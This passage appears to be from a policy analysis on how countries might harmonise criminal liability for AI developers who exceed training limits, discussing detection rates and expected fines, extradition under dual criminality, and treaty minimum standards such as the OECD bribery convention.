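If countries agreed on a common mental-state requirement, their expected penalties could still differ widely. Two countries could both adopt strict liability with the same $500 million fine, while one detected half of all overruns and the other detected a twentieth. The careful laboratory's expected penalty would be $2.5 million in the first and $250,000 in the second, so nine-tenths of the advantage of moving would remain. To remove it, countries would also have to match their audits and fines.

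A common standard would help more with extradition. Countries generally hand over a suspect only if the alleged conduct is a crime in both places. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to send Ian Norris, a British executive, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing was not a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. He was later extradited on charges of obstructing justice. An executive wanted for an accidental overrun could make the same argument in a country that punished only knowing violations.

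Treaties on business crime tend to set a minimum and leave stricter rules to each country. The OECD's convention against bribery, for example, requires its members to punish people who intentionally bribe foreign officials. An agreement on AI training could require every member to punish knowing violations and let each decide how to treat accidental ones. The developer with a refused licence and $2 billion at stake has by far the strongest reason to move, and it would still face punishment if it trained in another member country.
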